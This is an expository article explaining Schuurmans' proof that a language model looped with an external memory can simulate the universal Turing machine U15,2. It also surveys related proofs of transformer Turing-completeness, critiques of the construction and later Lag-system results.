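# Schuurmans' argument that memory-augmented language models are computationally universal

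## What is computational universality, and why would a language model lack it?

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Dale Schuurmans (2023) showed that an existing language model can simulate a universal Turing machine, without any change to its weights, when ordinary code calls it in a loop and connects it to an external memory. The combined system can therefore run any algorithm, given enough time and memory, but according to Schuurmans the model cannot do this on its own.

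Schuurmans, of Google Brain and the University of Alberta, used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Such a model takes in text, split into units called tokens, and computes the probability of each possible next token. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine these probabilities. Understanding why such a large program would fall short of a universal computer requires some theory of computation, starting with the Turing machine.

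### Turing machines and universality

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite set of rules and an unbounded tape, divided into cells, which it reads and writes one cell at a time. Schuurmans defines it as a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, b, q_0, T, f)$. The machine has finitely many states, which make up the set $Q$, and it starts in the one called $q_0$. The symbols that can stand on the tape form a second finite set, $\Sigma$, and one of them, $b$, marks an empty cell. The rules are in the transition function

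$$f: Q \times \Sigma \to \Sigma \times \{-1, +1\} \times Q,$$

which takes the current state and the symbol under the machine's head and gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move (one cell left or right) and the next state. $T$ is a set of halting pairs: when the machine is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol, it stops. At the outset the tape holds finitely many non-blank symbols. The machine then applies $f$ over and over until it meets a halting pair, and some computations never do.

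The machine that Schuurmans simulates, U15,2, has fifteen states, labelled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Its full table has thirty entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. For example, in state A the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, entering state B if it read 0 and staying in A if it read 1. It halts only when it reads 1 in state J.

U15,2 is universal, meaning that it can run any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. Alan Turing devised the universal machine in the 1930s to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of formal logic. Claude Shannon began a search for the smallest universal machines in 1956, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published U15,2 in 2009. When Schuurmans wrote, no known two-symbol universal machine had fewer states.

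A system is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can simulate a universal Turing machine. This matters because, according to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a mechanical procedure can. The thesis has no strict proof because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but every serious proposal for a general model of computation has turned out to be no stronger than Turing's. Given the thesis, showing that a system can run every algorithm only requires showing that it can follow the small rule table of one universal Turing machine.

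The tape must be unbounded, which is a weaker requirement than being infinite. At any point in a computation, the machine has visited finitely many cells, and each step adds at most one more, so the tape only needs to have no limit fixed in advance. Every physical computer has such a limit, but people still call a laptop universal because the same program keeps working, unchanged, when its owner installs more memory. The same distinction applies to numerical precision. A calculation that needs more and more digits has unbounded precision, and an ordinary computer can run it until its memory runs out, but no computer can store an arbitrary number with infinitely many digits.

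### Why a model alone looks like a finite automaton

Schuurmans starts by observing that a language model can only take into account a limited length of text, called its context window, which was about 4,096 tokens at the time. Schuurmans also has the model use greedy decoding, which means it always outputs its most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same output.

If a model has $V$ possible tokens and a window of $N$ tokens, there are $V^N$ ways to fill the window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats each of these as a state and the model as a rule for moving from one state to the next. Texts shorter than the window add more states, but very few by comparison. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in. Schuurmans takes the unaided model to be a finite automaton, which is a deterministic machine with a fixed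 number of internal states and no other memory.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, and a window of 4,096 tokens, the number of possible states has more than 18,000 digits. The number is still finite, so if such a model generates text indefinitely, the contents of its window must eventually recur, and from then on it will repeat itself forever.

Some simple tasks are beyond every finite automaton, such as reading two strings with a separator between them and reporting whether they are equal, however long they are. If an automaton has $k$ states and $2^n > k$, there are more binary strings of length $n$ than states, so two different strings, $u$ and $v$, must leave the automaton in the same state when it reaches the separator. It will then give the same answer after $u$ as after $v$, whatever the second string is. But if the second string is $u$,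 the right answer is "equal" after $u$ and "unequal" after $v$, so the automaton gets one of them wrong. For the illustrative model above, the argument applies once the strings reach about 61,300 bits, which is less than eight kilobytes, and a longer window only raises that threshold.

A Turing machine can check whether two strings are equal using only a handful of states. It marks the first symbol of the first string, moves past the separator, compares that symbol with the first unmarked symbol of the second string, marks that one too, and goes back for the next. Its progress is recorded on the tape, so the number of states need not grow with the length of the strings. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, list string equality, recognising palindromes and checking binary addition as tasks that no finite automaton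 can perform.

By 2022 researchers were combining multiple calls to a model. In least-to-most prompting, a technique from Denny Zhou and colleagues (Schuurmans among them), the model first breaks a hard question into easier ones. A program then gives these to the model one by one, along with the answers so far, until it reaches the final answer. David Dohan and colleagues studied a wider class of such arrangements, which they called language model cascades. Schuurmans asked whether an outside loop of this kind expands what the system can compute or is merely useful. If the automaton premise is right, the loop can expand it only by adding memory. Schuurmans' loop does this by fetching every prompt from an external store and writing the results back.

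### Proofs that choose the weights

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had proved three decades earlier, in 1992, that recurrent neural networks are Turing-complete, though in a different sense. These networks process a sequence one element at a time and carry a set of numbers forward from step to step. The proof relies on storing a data structure in a number. The digits of a single fraction can hold a stack of bits, where adding a bit shifts the digits one way and removing it shifts them back. Two stacks make a tape, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right. A longer tape therefore needs more digits.

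Current language models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws on other positions through a weighted average called attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) treats the proof by Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló, first published in 2019, as the fundamental proof of universality for transformers, and notes that many later works reuse its techniques. Their transformer generates one output for each step of the Turing machine, encoding the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the movement of its head. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues gave a shorter proof by showing that a transformer can imitate a recurrent network and then applying Siegelmann and Sontag's result. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted Pérez's technique to decoder-only transformers, the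 type now in general use, with some changes to the architecture.

In all these proofs, the mathematician picks the weights. The proofs therefore show that some transformer can simulate a Turing machine, but not whether one that a company has trained can. Schuurmans calls this the main difference from the 2023 result, which uses a trained model without changing its weights. He acknowledges that the older proofs have the advantage of needing no external memory.

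Later work has removed several of the less realistic assumptions. The setup in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to how people use language models. The paper constructs a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, on inputs of any length, when given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program for a simple two-tape machine, and the transformer executes the program by writing out its steps as chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. The weights are still set by hand, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic on numbers whose digit count grows logarithmically with the length of the input and the computation.

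Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, avoid the growing digits by treating the context window as a queue, in which the oldest token leaves at the front as a new one joins at the back. An automaton with an unbounded queue, known as a Post machine, is as powerful as a Turing machine because it can store the tape in the queue and cycle through it. The number of weights and their precision stay constant, and only the window has to grow, in proportion to the tape the computation uses. The paper proves that a constant-size transformer with a window of order $s(n)$ on inputs of length $n$ solves exactly the decision problems that a Turing machine can solve using on the order of $s(n)$ cells of tape. The simulation is slow, because moving the head one cell can require cycling through the whole queue. Their 2026 follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation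 with Transformers*, reduces the time per simulated step from order $s(n)$ to $s(n)^c$, where a large enough model can make $c$ arbitrarily close to zero.

Both of those papers assume hard attention, a simplification in which a position draws only on the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, gave the first proof for softmax attention. Softmax makes it hard to recover where the Turing machine's head is, so they instead simulate Minsky's counter machine, another universal device, which stores everything in a few counters. This suits softmax attention, which is good at counting. For arbitrary inputs, they also have to supply information about the relative positions of tokens, without which their construction cannot even recognise palindromes.

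### One system or a family of them

Cui and colleagues object that most of these theorems don't describe a language model in use. They distinguish two settings. The first has one fixed system, which consists of a trained transformer with a fixed context window and numerical precision, a rule for choosing the next token, and a context manager that decides what text the model receives at each step and what output to keep. Turing-completeness in this setting requires that, for every computable function, a single such system can compute it on inputs of every length. The second setting allows a family of models, with a longer window or higher precision for longer inputs.

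They compare the second setting to Boolean circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so it handles inputs of only one length. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine solves a problem in time $t(n)$, then for each length $n$, a circuit of size at most proportional to $t(n)^2$ solves it for inputs of that length. This result relates circuit size to running time, but it doesn't make a circuit a universal computer. The entries for window and precision below follow Cui and colleagues' classification.

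| Proof | Weights | Context window | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues (2019) | hand-built | input plus all generated tokens | unbounded |
| Qiu and colleagues | hand-built | input plus all generated tokens | logarithmic in input plus steps |
| Li and Wang (2025) | hand-built | grows with the tape used | constant |
| Jiang and colleagues | hand-built | input plus all generated tokens | unbounded |
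| Schuurmans (2023) | trained | fixed | fixed |

The classification fits deployed models, but it is a little unfair to Li and Wang. Their transformer keeps all its parameters as the window lengthens, except for the encoding of token positions, which an explicit formula adjusts. This is close to giving a Turing machine more tape, though a Turing machine's rules stay the same when its tape is extended.

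### The dispute over the premise

Whether the automaton premise holds therefore depends on whether the window counts as part of the model. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, a postdoctoral researcher at Rockefeller University who studies decision making in fruit flies (Middlebrooks, *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation*, 2024), first argued in an April 2023 blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, that it is easy to show transformers are not Turing-complete, because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. He later withdrew the argument in a correction note, having learned that a transformer's width does not affect how many tokens it can process and that attention can in principle run over a sequence of any length. A model might do badly on texts longer than those it was trained on, but he regards that as a matter of training. Because the growing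 text can serve as storage, the correction reopened the question of whether transformers are Turing-complete.

Even after the correction, he maintained as of October 2024 that nobody had shown the standard transformer to be Turing-complete without add-ons or changes to its essential properties. He judged that five of the sixteen papers he reviewed wrongly claimed to have shown this. On precision, he objects only to proofs that need infinitely many digits. In his view, using more precise numbers when a computation requires them is like moving to a computer with more memory.

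Cui and colleagues, who credit the post as their inspiration, reply that real systems have a maximum window and a fixed number format, and that when a text exceeds the window, something other than the transformer must determine how to handle it. The two positions are compatible because Akhlaghpour's correction concerns the architecture, whose formula sets no maximum length, while Cui and colleagues describe deployed systems. Schuurmans' premise was about the models of the day, with their 4,096-token windows, so the correction does not refute it if it is read as a claim about deployed models.

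A result from September 2026 suggests that the architecture may be limited too. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) allow text of any length but fix everything else, including the precision. They prove that no such transformer can perform tasks in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer, as when one keeps adding "+1" to a sum, on inputs of every length. These transformers fail because rounding makes the widely used rotary encoding of token positions begin to repeat itself and turns small attention weights into exactly zero.

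Qiao and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion for transformers with infinite precision. Changing one token of an input of length $n$, other than the last, shifts the output scores of an $L$-layer transformer by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$. In a long enough sum, changing one digit changes the correct answer but barely changes the scores, so the model cannot keep a fixed margin between its top two choices. Greedy decoding doesn't need a fixed margin, however, and Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an infinite-precision transformer is Turing-complete without further assumptions.

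None of this contradicts the positive proofs, which relax what Qiao and colleagues hold fixed. Li and Wang adjust the position encoding as the window grows. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so the scores don't stay within the fixed limits that the bound on the output scores depends on. For a fixed transformer, Qiao and colleagues add a memory, as Schuurmans does. They prove that, for any Turing machine, finite-precision transformers in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools can reproduce it on inputs of any length.

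## How does the construction simulate a universal Turing machine?

Schuurmans connects the language model to a dictionary through a few dozen lines of Python. The dictionary holds everything that must last between calls to the model, including the prompts. The model serves as the processor, while the code copies text between it and the dictionary, adjusts a counter and checks whether to stop. Schuurmans calls the arrangement a stored instruction computer, after John von Neumann's 1945 design for a machine that keeps its instructions and data in the same memory.

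### The loop and its memory

The dictionary, `MEMORY`, is an associative memory, which stores a value under each name. It stores fifteen prompts, one for each state of U15,2, under the letters A to O. It stores the number of the tape cell under the head as `i`, and the value of each tape cell, 0 or 1, under that cell's number. The entry `MEMORY['op']` is the instruction register, which holds the full text of the next prompt.

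In outline, the main loop is:

```
repeat:
    if op is "halt", stop
    prompt = op, with stored values in place of every @[x]
    answer = model(prompt)
    answer = answer, with stored values in place of every %[x]
    carry out each assignment in answer:  name = "value"
    carry out each update in the rest:    name += n  or  name -= n
```

The `@` substitution replaces patterns in a prompt with stored values before the model receives it. It repeats until no pattern remains, because one pattern can sit inside another. The `%` substitution does the same for the model's output, but makes only one pass because repeated substitution would never finish. When the output selects prompt A as the next instruction, the code inserts the text of prompt A, which itself contains `%[A]`.

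Next, the code looks for assignments. The value in an assignment can be an entire prompt that contains quotation marks, so the parser reads to the last line break directly followed by a quotation mark. Once it has stored all the values, it passes the leftover text to another parser, which looks for `+=` and `-=`. The stored prompts contain these signs too, but the leftover text no longer includes those prompts, so the counter changes only once per cycle.

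If this surrounding code could run any algorithm by itself, the result would be trivial. Schuurmans therefore restricts it to processing that a finite automaton could do. Regular expressions, which search text for simple patterns, meet this condition. So does adding whole numbers, because an automaton can work digit by digit and remember only the carry. Unlimited nesting of `@` patterns would break the restriction, since it can simulate a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than a finite automaton, but the program never nests them more than two deep. Even so, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini judged that the parsers weaken the 2023 result by taking over some of the computation.

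### The prompt program

The loop can run many programs, and the stored prompts determine which one it runs. The prompt for state A starts with `@[boot]`, which the code replaces with a long block of worked examples. After that comes a default answer:

```
result = " op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1 "
```

This is U15,2's rule for reading a 0 in state A: go to state B, write 0 in the current cell and move right. The next line overrides the default if the cell contains a 1:

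```
if @[@[i]]==1 then result = " op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "
```

The last line is just `$result`, and the correct continuation is whatever value `result` has by then.

The expression `@[@[i]]` reads the tape. If the head is on cell 7, the first substitution pass replaces the inner `@[i]` with 7, and the second replaces the outer pattern with the contents of cell 7. The model therefore receives the condition as either `0==1` or `1==1`, without the cell number. Its output refers to the current cell only as `%[i]`, and the code fills in the number afterwards.

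Thirteen of the other prompts have the same form, with different letters, symbols and directions. The prompt for state F has no condition, because in that state the machine writes 1, moves left and goes to state D whatever symbol it reads. Schuurmans compares the notation to the first assembly languages of the 1940s, in which programmers also used readable labels to mark where a program should jump.

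The `boot` block contains thirteen worked examples. Each gives a default, a condition that is either true or false, the line `$result` and the right answer. The examples are identical to thirteen of the cases the model later has to answer, namely both cases for states A, B, C, D, J and K, and one for N, so the model could get these right by copying. The remaining sixteen cases are not in the examples, so the model has to apply the pattern to new combinations of letters and symbols.

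The prompts and the rule table in the 2023 paper differ on one rule. When the machine reads a 0 in state G, it moves right according to the table but left according to the prompt. The prompt is correct, since the machine also moves left in Neary and Woods' *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (2009), and Schuurmans and colleagues printed the corrected rule in 2024.

### Four cycles of a run

Before a run, the code stores the `boot` block and the fifteen prompts, copies the starting tape into numbered entries, sets `i` to the head's starting cell and puts prompt A into `op`. During the run, when a prompt refers to a cell that has no entry yet, the code creates one with the blank symbol, 0, so the tape can grow for as long as the dictionary can.

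Suppose the tape is 0, 0, 1, in cells 0 to 2, and the head starts on cell 0. In the first cycle, the code expands prompt A. Cell 0 contains a 0, so the condition becomes `0==1`. This is false, so the model should output the default. In that output, the code replaces `%[B]` with the text of prompt B and `%[i]` with 0. The assignments then put prompt B into `op` and write 0 into cell 0, after which `i+=1` moves the head to cell 1. The write must come before the move, and the code ensures this by filling in the cell number before it changes `i`.

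| Cycle | Rule | Model's output | `op` afterwards | `i` afterwards | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | A reads 0 | `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1` | B | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | B reads 0 | `op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1` | C | 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | C reads 1 | `op="%[E]" %[i]="0" i-=1` | E | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | E reads 1 | `op="%[D]" %[i]="1" i-=1` | D | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

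The table gives only the letter of the prompt in `op`. In the third and fourth cycles, the head reads a 1, so the condition is true and the model must give the second answer instead of the default.

Continuing this run would expose a small bug in the published code. In the fifth cycle, D reads 0 and moves left to cell −1. F then writes a 1 there and moves to cell −2, where D must read the tape again. But the `@` pattern accepts only letters, digits and underscores between its brackets, so the code cannot look up a cell with a negative number, and the condition would reach the model without the cell's value. The fix is simple because the pattern for assignments already accepts a minus sign.

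### How an algorithm gets onto the tape

The three-cell tape above shows the mechanics but is far too short to encode a program. To run an algorithm on U15,2, one first translates it into what Neary and Woods call a bi-tag system, a set of rules for rewriting a string. Each step removes one or two symbols from the front of the string and adds others at the end. They prove that bi-tag systems can simulate every Turing machine.

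The tape holds the encoded rules on the left and the encoded string on the right. U15,2 has only two symbols, so each symbol of the string becomes a run of 01 pairs. The first symbol, for example, is 010101, and later ones are longer. The machine finds the right rule by crossing off one marker among the rules for each 01 pair at the front of the string. It then copies that rule's output to the end of the string, restores the markers and starts again with the next symbol.

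A halt symbol has so many pairs that the count moves the head to the left end of the rules, where the machine reads a 1 in state J and stops. The head never goes further left, so a correctly encoded program that starts at cell 0 should never trigger the bug with negative cell numbers.

This simulation is very slow. According to Neary and Woods, U15,2 takes at most on the order of $t^6$ steps to simulate $t$ steps of an ordinary one-tape Turing machine. For a 100-step computation, that bound is a trillion steps times some constant, and every step in the 2023 construction is a call to the language model.

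### Why 29 checks are enough

Since U15,2 is universal, it only remains to prove that the loop follows it exactly, for however long it runs. Schuurmans does this by induction on the number of cycles. The claim is that three things hold at the start of every cycle:

- the numbered entries in `MEMORY` match the machine's tape, with missing entries counting as blank;
- `i` is the position of the machine's head;
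- `op` holds the prompt for the machine's current state.

The code makes all three conditions true at the start. Suppose they hold at the start of some cycle, when the machine is in state $q$ and reads the symbol $\sigma$. Its transition function gives $f(q, \sigma) = (\sigma', m, q')$. The loop sends the model the prompt for $q$ with $\sigma$ filled in. If the output is correct, the parsers write $\sigma'$ into the current cell, change `i` by $m$ and put the prompt for $q'$ into `op`, so all three conditions hold at the start of the next cycle. When state J reads a 1, the correct output sets `op` to "halt", and the loop stops at its next test.

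The one remaining condition in this argument is that the model responds correctly to 29 prompts. U15,2's table has thirty entries, but the two for state F produce the same prompt. Schuurmans sent all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM 540B with greedy decoding, and the model produced the right instruction each time. Its output for F lacks the outer pair of quotation marks, but the parsers don't need them.

A run of a billion cycles uses no prompts beyond these 29. The head may be millions of cells from where it started, but its position and the rest of the tape stay in the dictionary. Each call includes no text from earlier calls, so the prompts don't get longer as the computation goes on. A model with a fixed context window can therefore take part in a computation that needs unlimited memory. Because the set of prompts is fixed, the proof doesn't require a long test run, and the 2023 paper doesn't include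 one.

The argument requires the model to give the same output every time it receives the same prompt. If one call in a million went wrong at random, a run of a million cycles would have only about a 37% chance of having no errors. Schuurmans relied on greedy decoding for this consistency in 2023. In their 2024 work, he and his colleagues also fix any random seeds that affect the output.

Schuurmans and his co-authors have since used the same kind of finite check on larger sets of rules. In 2024, they verified 2,027 rules of a different universal system on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans verified a version with 1,857 rules on Llama 4, a Meta model with public weights. They had already done this on a version of Gemini, but that model has since been deprecated, so outsiders could no longer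 repeat the check. Each proof applies to one particular model, and other people can verify it only while they can run that model.

### The difficulties Schuurmans reports

The argument is simple, but getting a model to produce the 29 outputs was hard. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle, and some of the other language models he tried failed. The prompts took effort to design. Their terse notation is hard for people to read, but compactness seemed essential for correct results.

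Conditionals were the biggest problem. Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if the cell contains a 1, do this, else do that", so each prompt gives a default first and then a single "if-then" that may override it.

The same weakness influenced the choice of Turing machine. U6,4, another machine from Neary and Woods, has six states and four symbols, which makes 24 state-symbol combinations instead of 30. But with four possible symbols in each cell, a prompt needs a default and three conditionals, and Schuurmans could not get such a series to work directly. Adding "phantom" states let him split up the conditionals but made the construction much harder to follow. U15,2 has only two symbols, so one conditional per prompt is enough.

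Schuurmans expected better models to ease these problems, and the later results suggest they have. The Llama 4 check uses a single prompt containing all 1,857 rules, and the model applies each one correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues still needed an automated trial-and-error search to find that prompt. The search revised the prompt in response to the rules the model got wrong.

Earlier versions of the 2023 work simulated Rule 110 instead of a Turing machine. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Schuurmans says it makes more attractive pictures, but it is only weakly universal. Woods and Neary, in *Small semi-weakly universal Turing machines*, define a weak Turing machine as one whose tape has one word repeated forever to the left of the input and another repeated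 forever to the right, instead of the usual blanks.

To simulate an arbitrary Turing machine, Rule 110 needs an unbounded repeating pattern in place before it starts. Schuurmans' dictionary gives every new cell the same symbol, so the surrounding code would have had to generate the pattern. He found U15,2 more convincing because it needs only a finite starting tape.

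## Is it the model that is universal, or the memory and code around it?

A table of 29 lines, each pairing one of the prompts with its correct answer, could replace Flan-U-PaLM in Schuurmans' loop. The loop would run exactly as before, because the proof relies only on the model giving those 29 answers. A Turing machine is a finite set of rules with an unbounded tape, so anything that can apply U15,2's rules becomes universal once it has such a tape. On this view, the universality comes from the memory, and a model with 540 billion weights is far larger than the task requires.

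The model does even less than the table suggests. The stored prompts contain U15,2's rules, and every prompt except the one for state F includes both possible answers. The model only has to evaluate a condition such as `0==1` and copy the matching answer, which one line of ordinary code could also do.

Part of this objection applies to every computer. A processor also has a fixed number of internal states and can do little without memory, yet nobody concludes that a laptop's memory chips are the real computer. Universality is a property of the whole system. The objection does raise the question of how much of the computation the model does and how much the surrounding memory and code do.

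### How much work the outside code does

Schuurmans wanted the model to do as much of the computation as possible, so he limited the outside code to finite-state operations. Such code cannot be universal by itself, but it could still be universal with a memory, because a Turing machine's rule table is also finite-state.

A small change to the prompts shows that the published code is already of this kind. Suppose the dictionary holds U15,2's thirty rules under the names A0, A1, B0 and so on, and the prompt for state A is shortened to `@[A@[@[i]]]`. If the head is on cell 7 and that cell contains a 0, the code turns the prompt into `@[A@[7]]`, then into `@[A0]`, and finally into the stored rule, `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`. The code has looked up the right rule before the model receives anything, so the model only has to repeat its input. A program that echoes its input could replace the model,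 and the loop would still simulate U15,2.

This version nests the substitutions three deep and Schuurmans' prompts stop at two, but any fixed depth is finite-state by his criterion. The code keeps substituting until no pattern is left, so only the prompts limit the depth. In Schuurmans' own program the model does choose between the two answers, but that is because of how he wrote the prompts. The restriction on the outside code doesn't guarantee it.

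The counter `i` is another test of the restriction, since it has no upper limit and Python stores integers of any size. Schuurmans treats addition as finite-state, while Cui and colleagues say that no finite automaton can do binary addition. Both are right because they assume different input formats. Schuurmans' automaton reads the two numbers side by side, whereas Cui and colleagues' reads one after the other and would have to store all of the first. Schuurmans' loop only adds or subtracts 1, which an automaton can do with either format if it starts from the last digit.

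Finding the cell is harder to defend. The dictionary has to find the entry whose name matches the counter, and no finite automaton can compare two strings of unlimited length. A Turing machine doesn't need to do this because the next cell is always beside the current one. In Schuurmans' design, the comparison is part of the memory, much as address circuits are part of a physical computer's memory. But it is still computation outside the model, and it grows with the tape.

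The argument still supports a claim about an existing model. Someone would have to write the 29-line table for this purpose, whereas Google had trained Flan-U-PaLM for other purposes and Schuurmans got it to follow U15,2's rules using text alone. He described this as isolating "a sufficiently reliable subset" of the model's behaviour. This was a real finding in January 2023, since some other models failed the same test. But it concerns how well one model followed a certain kind of prompt, and the 29 checks don't show that the model would respond correctly to any other prompt.

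### What kind of proof this is

Schuurmans calls his checks a brute force proof. The induction from single steps to whole runs is ordinary mathematics, but its premise, that the model gives 29 correct answers, is an observation. Cui and colleagues object that the paper offers experimental evidence that a real model can perform each step, but no constructive proof of how a transformer does so.

Their own paper shows that such a construction is not hard to find, at least for simple rules. They prove that for any function that takes two symbols and returns one, there is a transformer with a two-symbol context window that computes it under greedy decoding. Such a transformer is effectively a lookup table. Like the older proofs with hand-picked weights, this one explains exactly how the steps happen, whereas Schuurmans' check concerns a real model and doesn't explain how it works.

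The 2023 result would be more convincing if other people could repeat it. Google did not release the weights of Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and the published code leaves out the function that contacts the model, so outsiders have only the printed outputs. The check on Llama 4 is the only later one they can repeat indefinitely, because they can keep a copy of the weights. They also need the system prompt, which Lewandowski and colleagues said they would publish along with their verification script.

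Akhlaghpour's complaint about add-ons in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* applies to the external dictionary, though Schuurmans never presented the dictionary as anything but an add-on. The sharpest published criticism of the 2023 paper is still Schuurmans' own, that the parsers do part of the model's work. In 2024 he and his colleagues set out to remove the parsers.

### Replacing the dictionary with a queue

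Their replacement is a Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the rule for that combination, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol to the end, the string rotates forever.

A Lag system, unlike the Post machine behind Li and Wang's proof, has no finite-state controller beside its queue, so its string has to hold everything, including the state of the machine it simulates. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore make each symbol a triple of a tape cell's content, the machine's state if the head is on that cell, and a marker that helps to move the head. The symbol # marks the end of the tape.

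Each rule reads two symbols, the one about to move to the back and its right-hand neighbour. This makes it easy to move the head left. In the following simplified example, brackets mark the position of the head:

```
 a   b  [c]  d      front pair a, b:    append a
 b  [c]  d   a      front pair b, [c]:  append [b]
[c]  d   a  [b]     front pair [c], d:  append c
 d   a  [b]  c      the head is now on b
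```

In the second step, b goes to the back with the mark because its right-hand neighbour has it. In the third, c goes to the back without the mark. The full construction uses one trip round the string to write the new symbol and another to shift the head, so a left move takes $2n$ steps on a string of $n$ symbols.

Moving right is much harder, because no rule can pass a mark from a symbol to the one on its right. The mark has to go left almost all the way round the circle, and the system has to detect when it has gone far enough. The solution resembles a clock. One mark stays at the starting position, a fast mark circles the string, and a slow mark moves one place left each time the fast one completes a circuit. When the slow mark arrives just to the right of the starting position, a rule for that pair of marks sends a final signal round the circle to fix the head there. The slow mark is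 necessary because the fast one would move on before the signal reached it.

A right move takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$ steps, each of which is a call to the language model:

| Symbols in the string | Calls for a left move | Calls for a right move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 840 |
| 100 | 200 | 980,400 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 998,004,000 |

The 2023 loop needs one call to move in either direction, however long the tape is, because its dictionary gives direct access to any cell. Without such a dictionary, a move can take more calls.

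### Why some rules must emit two symbols

If every rule appends exactly one symbol, the string never changes length, since each step also deletes one. The system is then no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input, so it cannot be universal. With 262 possible symbols, there are at most $262^n$ strings of length $n$, so every run either halts or returns to an earlier string and loops forever. Running the system for long enough therefore determines whether it halts, whereas Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for all Turing machines.

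The string must therefore be able to grow. When the head moves right onto the # symbol, a special rule replaces the # with two symbols, a blank cell that now holds the head and a new #. In the Lag system that Schuurmans and colleagues derived from U15,2, only 16 of the 2,027 rules emit two symbols, but without them the system would be a linear bounded automaton rather than a universal computer.

To test this system on a language model, they gave each of the 262 symbols a two-token code and wrote a system prompt, a block of text placed before every input, that contained several copies of the full rule set. For each rule, they sent the model (gemini-1.5-pro-001) this prompt followed by the four tokens for a pair of symbols. The model had to answer with the correct two or four tokens and then stop, and it did so for all 2,027 rules.

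### What stays outside the model

Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that an "unaided" language model can simulate a universal Turing machine. The outside code does less than it did in 2023, since it no longer searches for assignments, does arithmetic or looks up addresses. But something outside the model still has to store the growing string, resend the system prompt with each call, move the two-symbol window forward one place, append the answer to the string and check for a halt symbol.

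This also differs from ordinary text generation, in which a model adds each token directly after the text it has just processed. Here the model receives the first two symbols of the string, and its output goes at the end, possibly millions of symbols away. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this "might seem peculiar", given that training teaches a model to predict the next token. They point out that the procedure reduces to the ordinary one when the whole string fits in the window. That never happens in their simulation, because the window holds two symbols and the string always has at least three.

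The lookup-table objection also still applies, because the 2,027 rules are in the system prompt and the model's task is to find the right line and copy the answer. The unbounded memory is still outside the model, although it is now a plain string instead of a dictionary. "Unaided" is fair as a comparison with 2023, but the universal system is still a model plus a memory and a procedure for using it.

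### How little universality requires

Schuurmans and colleagues prove something very close to the lookup-table objection. An n-gram model is an old, simple language model that uses a table to predict the next token from the previous $n-1$. They show that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under their decoding procedure, since the longest rules have two symbols of input and two of output. A table of 2,027 entries, with no neural network, is therefore as universal as Gemini. A 3-gram model is enough to simulate any linear bounded automaton.

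Many unlikely systems are universal. The writer Gwern Branwen's *‘computability’ directory* lists Schuurmans' 2023 paper near a proof by Hull and Zakharevich that flat origami is Turing-complete. A system needs only a few reliable operations and unlimited memory to be universal, so universality is not evidence of intelligence and cannot distinguish a capable language model from a useless one.

Schuurmans has taken this idea further than his critics have. The 2024 paper ends with a conjecture, which it calls extreme, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly already a universal computer. On this view, training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. In *Language Models and Computation*, a talk at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, Schuurmans (2025) asserted, rather than conjectured, that autoregressive decoding, in which a model's output becomes part of its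 later input, supports universal computation "even without pre-training".

In January 2026, Lewandowski and colleagues published evidence from experiments on small untrained networks. They froze each network's random weights and trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, around it. The encoder assigns a list of numbers to each symbol of a universal Lag system, and the decoder translates such lists back into symbols. They wanted to find a code in which the random network's output is correct for all 1,857 rules. They tried 30 random initialisations on three architectures: an attention network, a recurrent network and one that updates some of its own weights as it reads. With lists of 64 numbers, every run succeeded within 20,000 rounds of training, and some needed only about 1,000.

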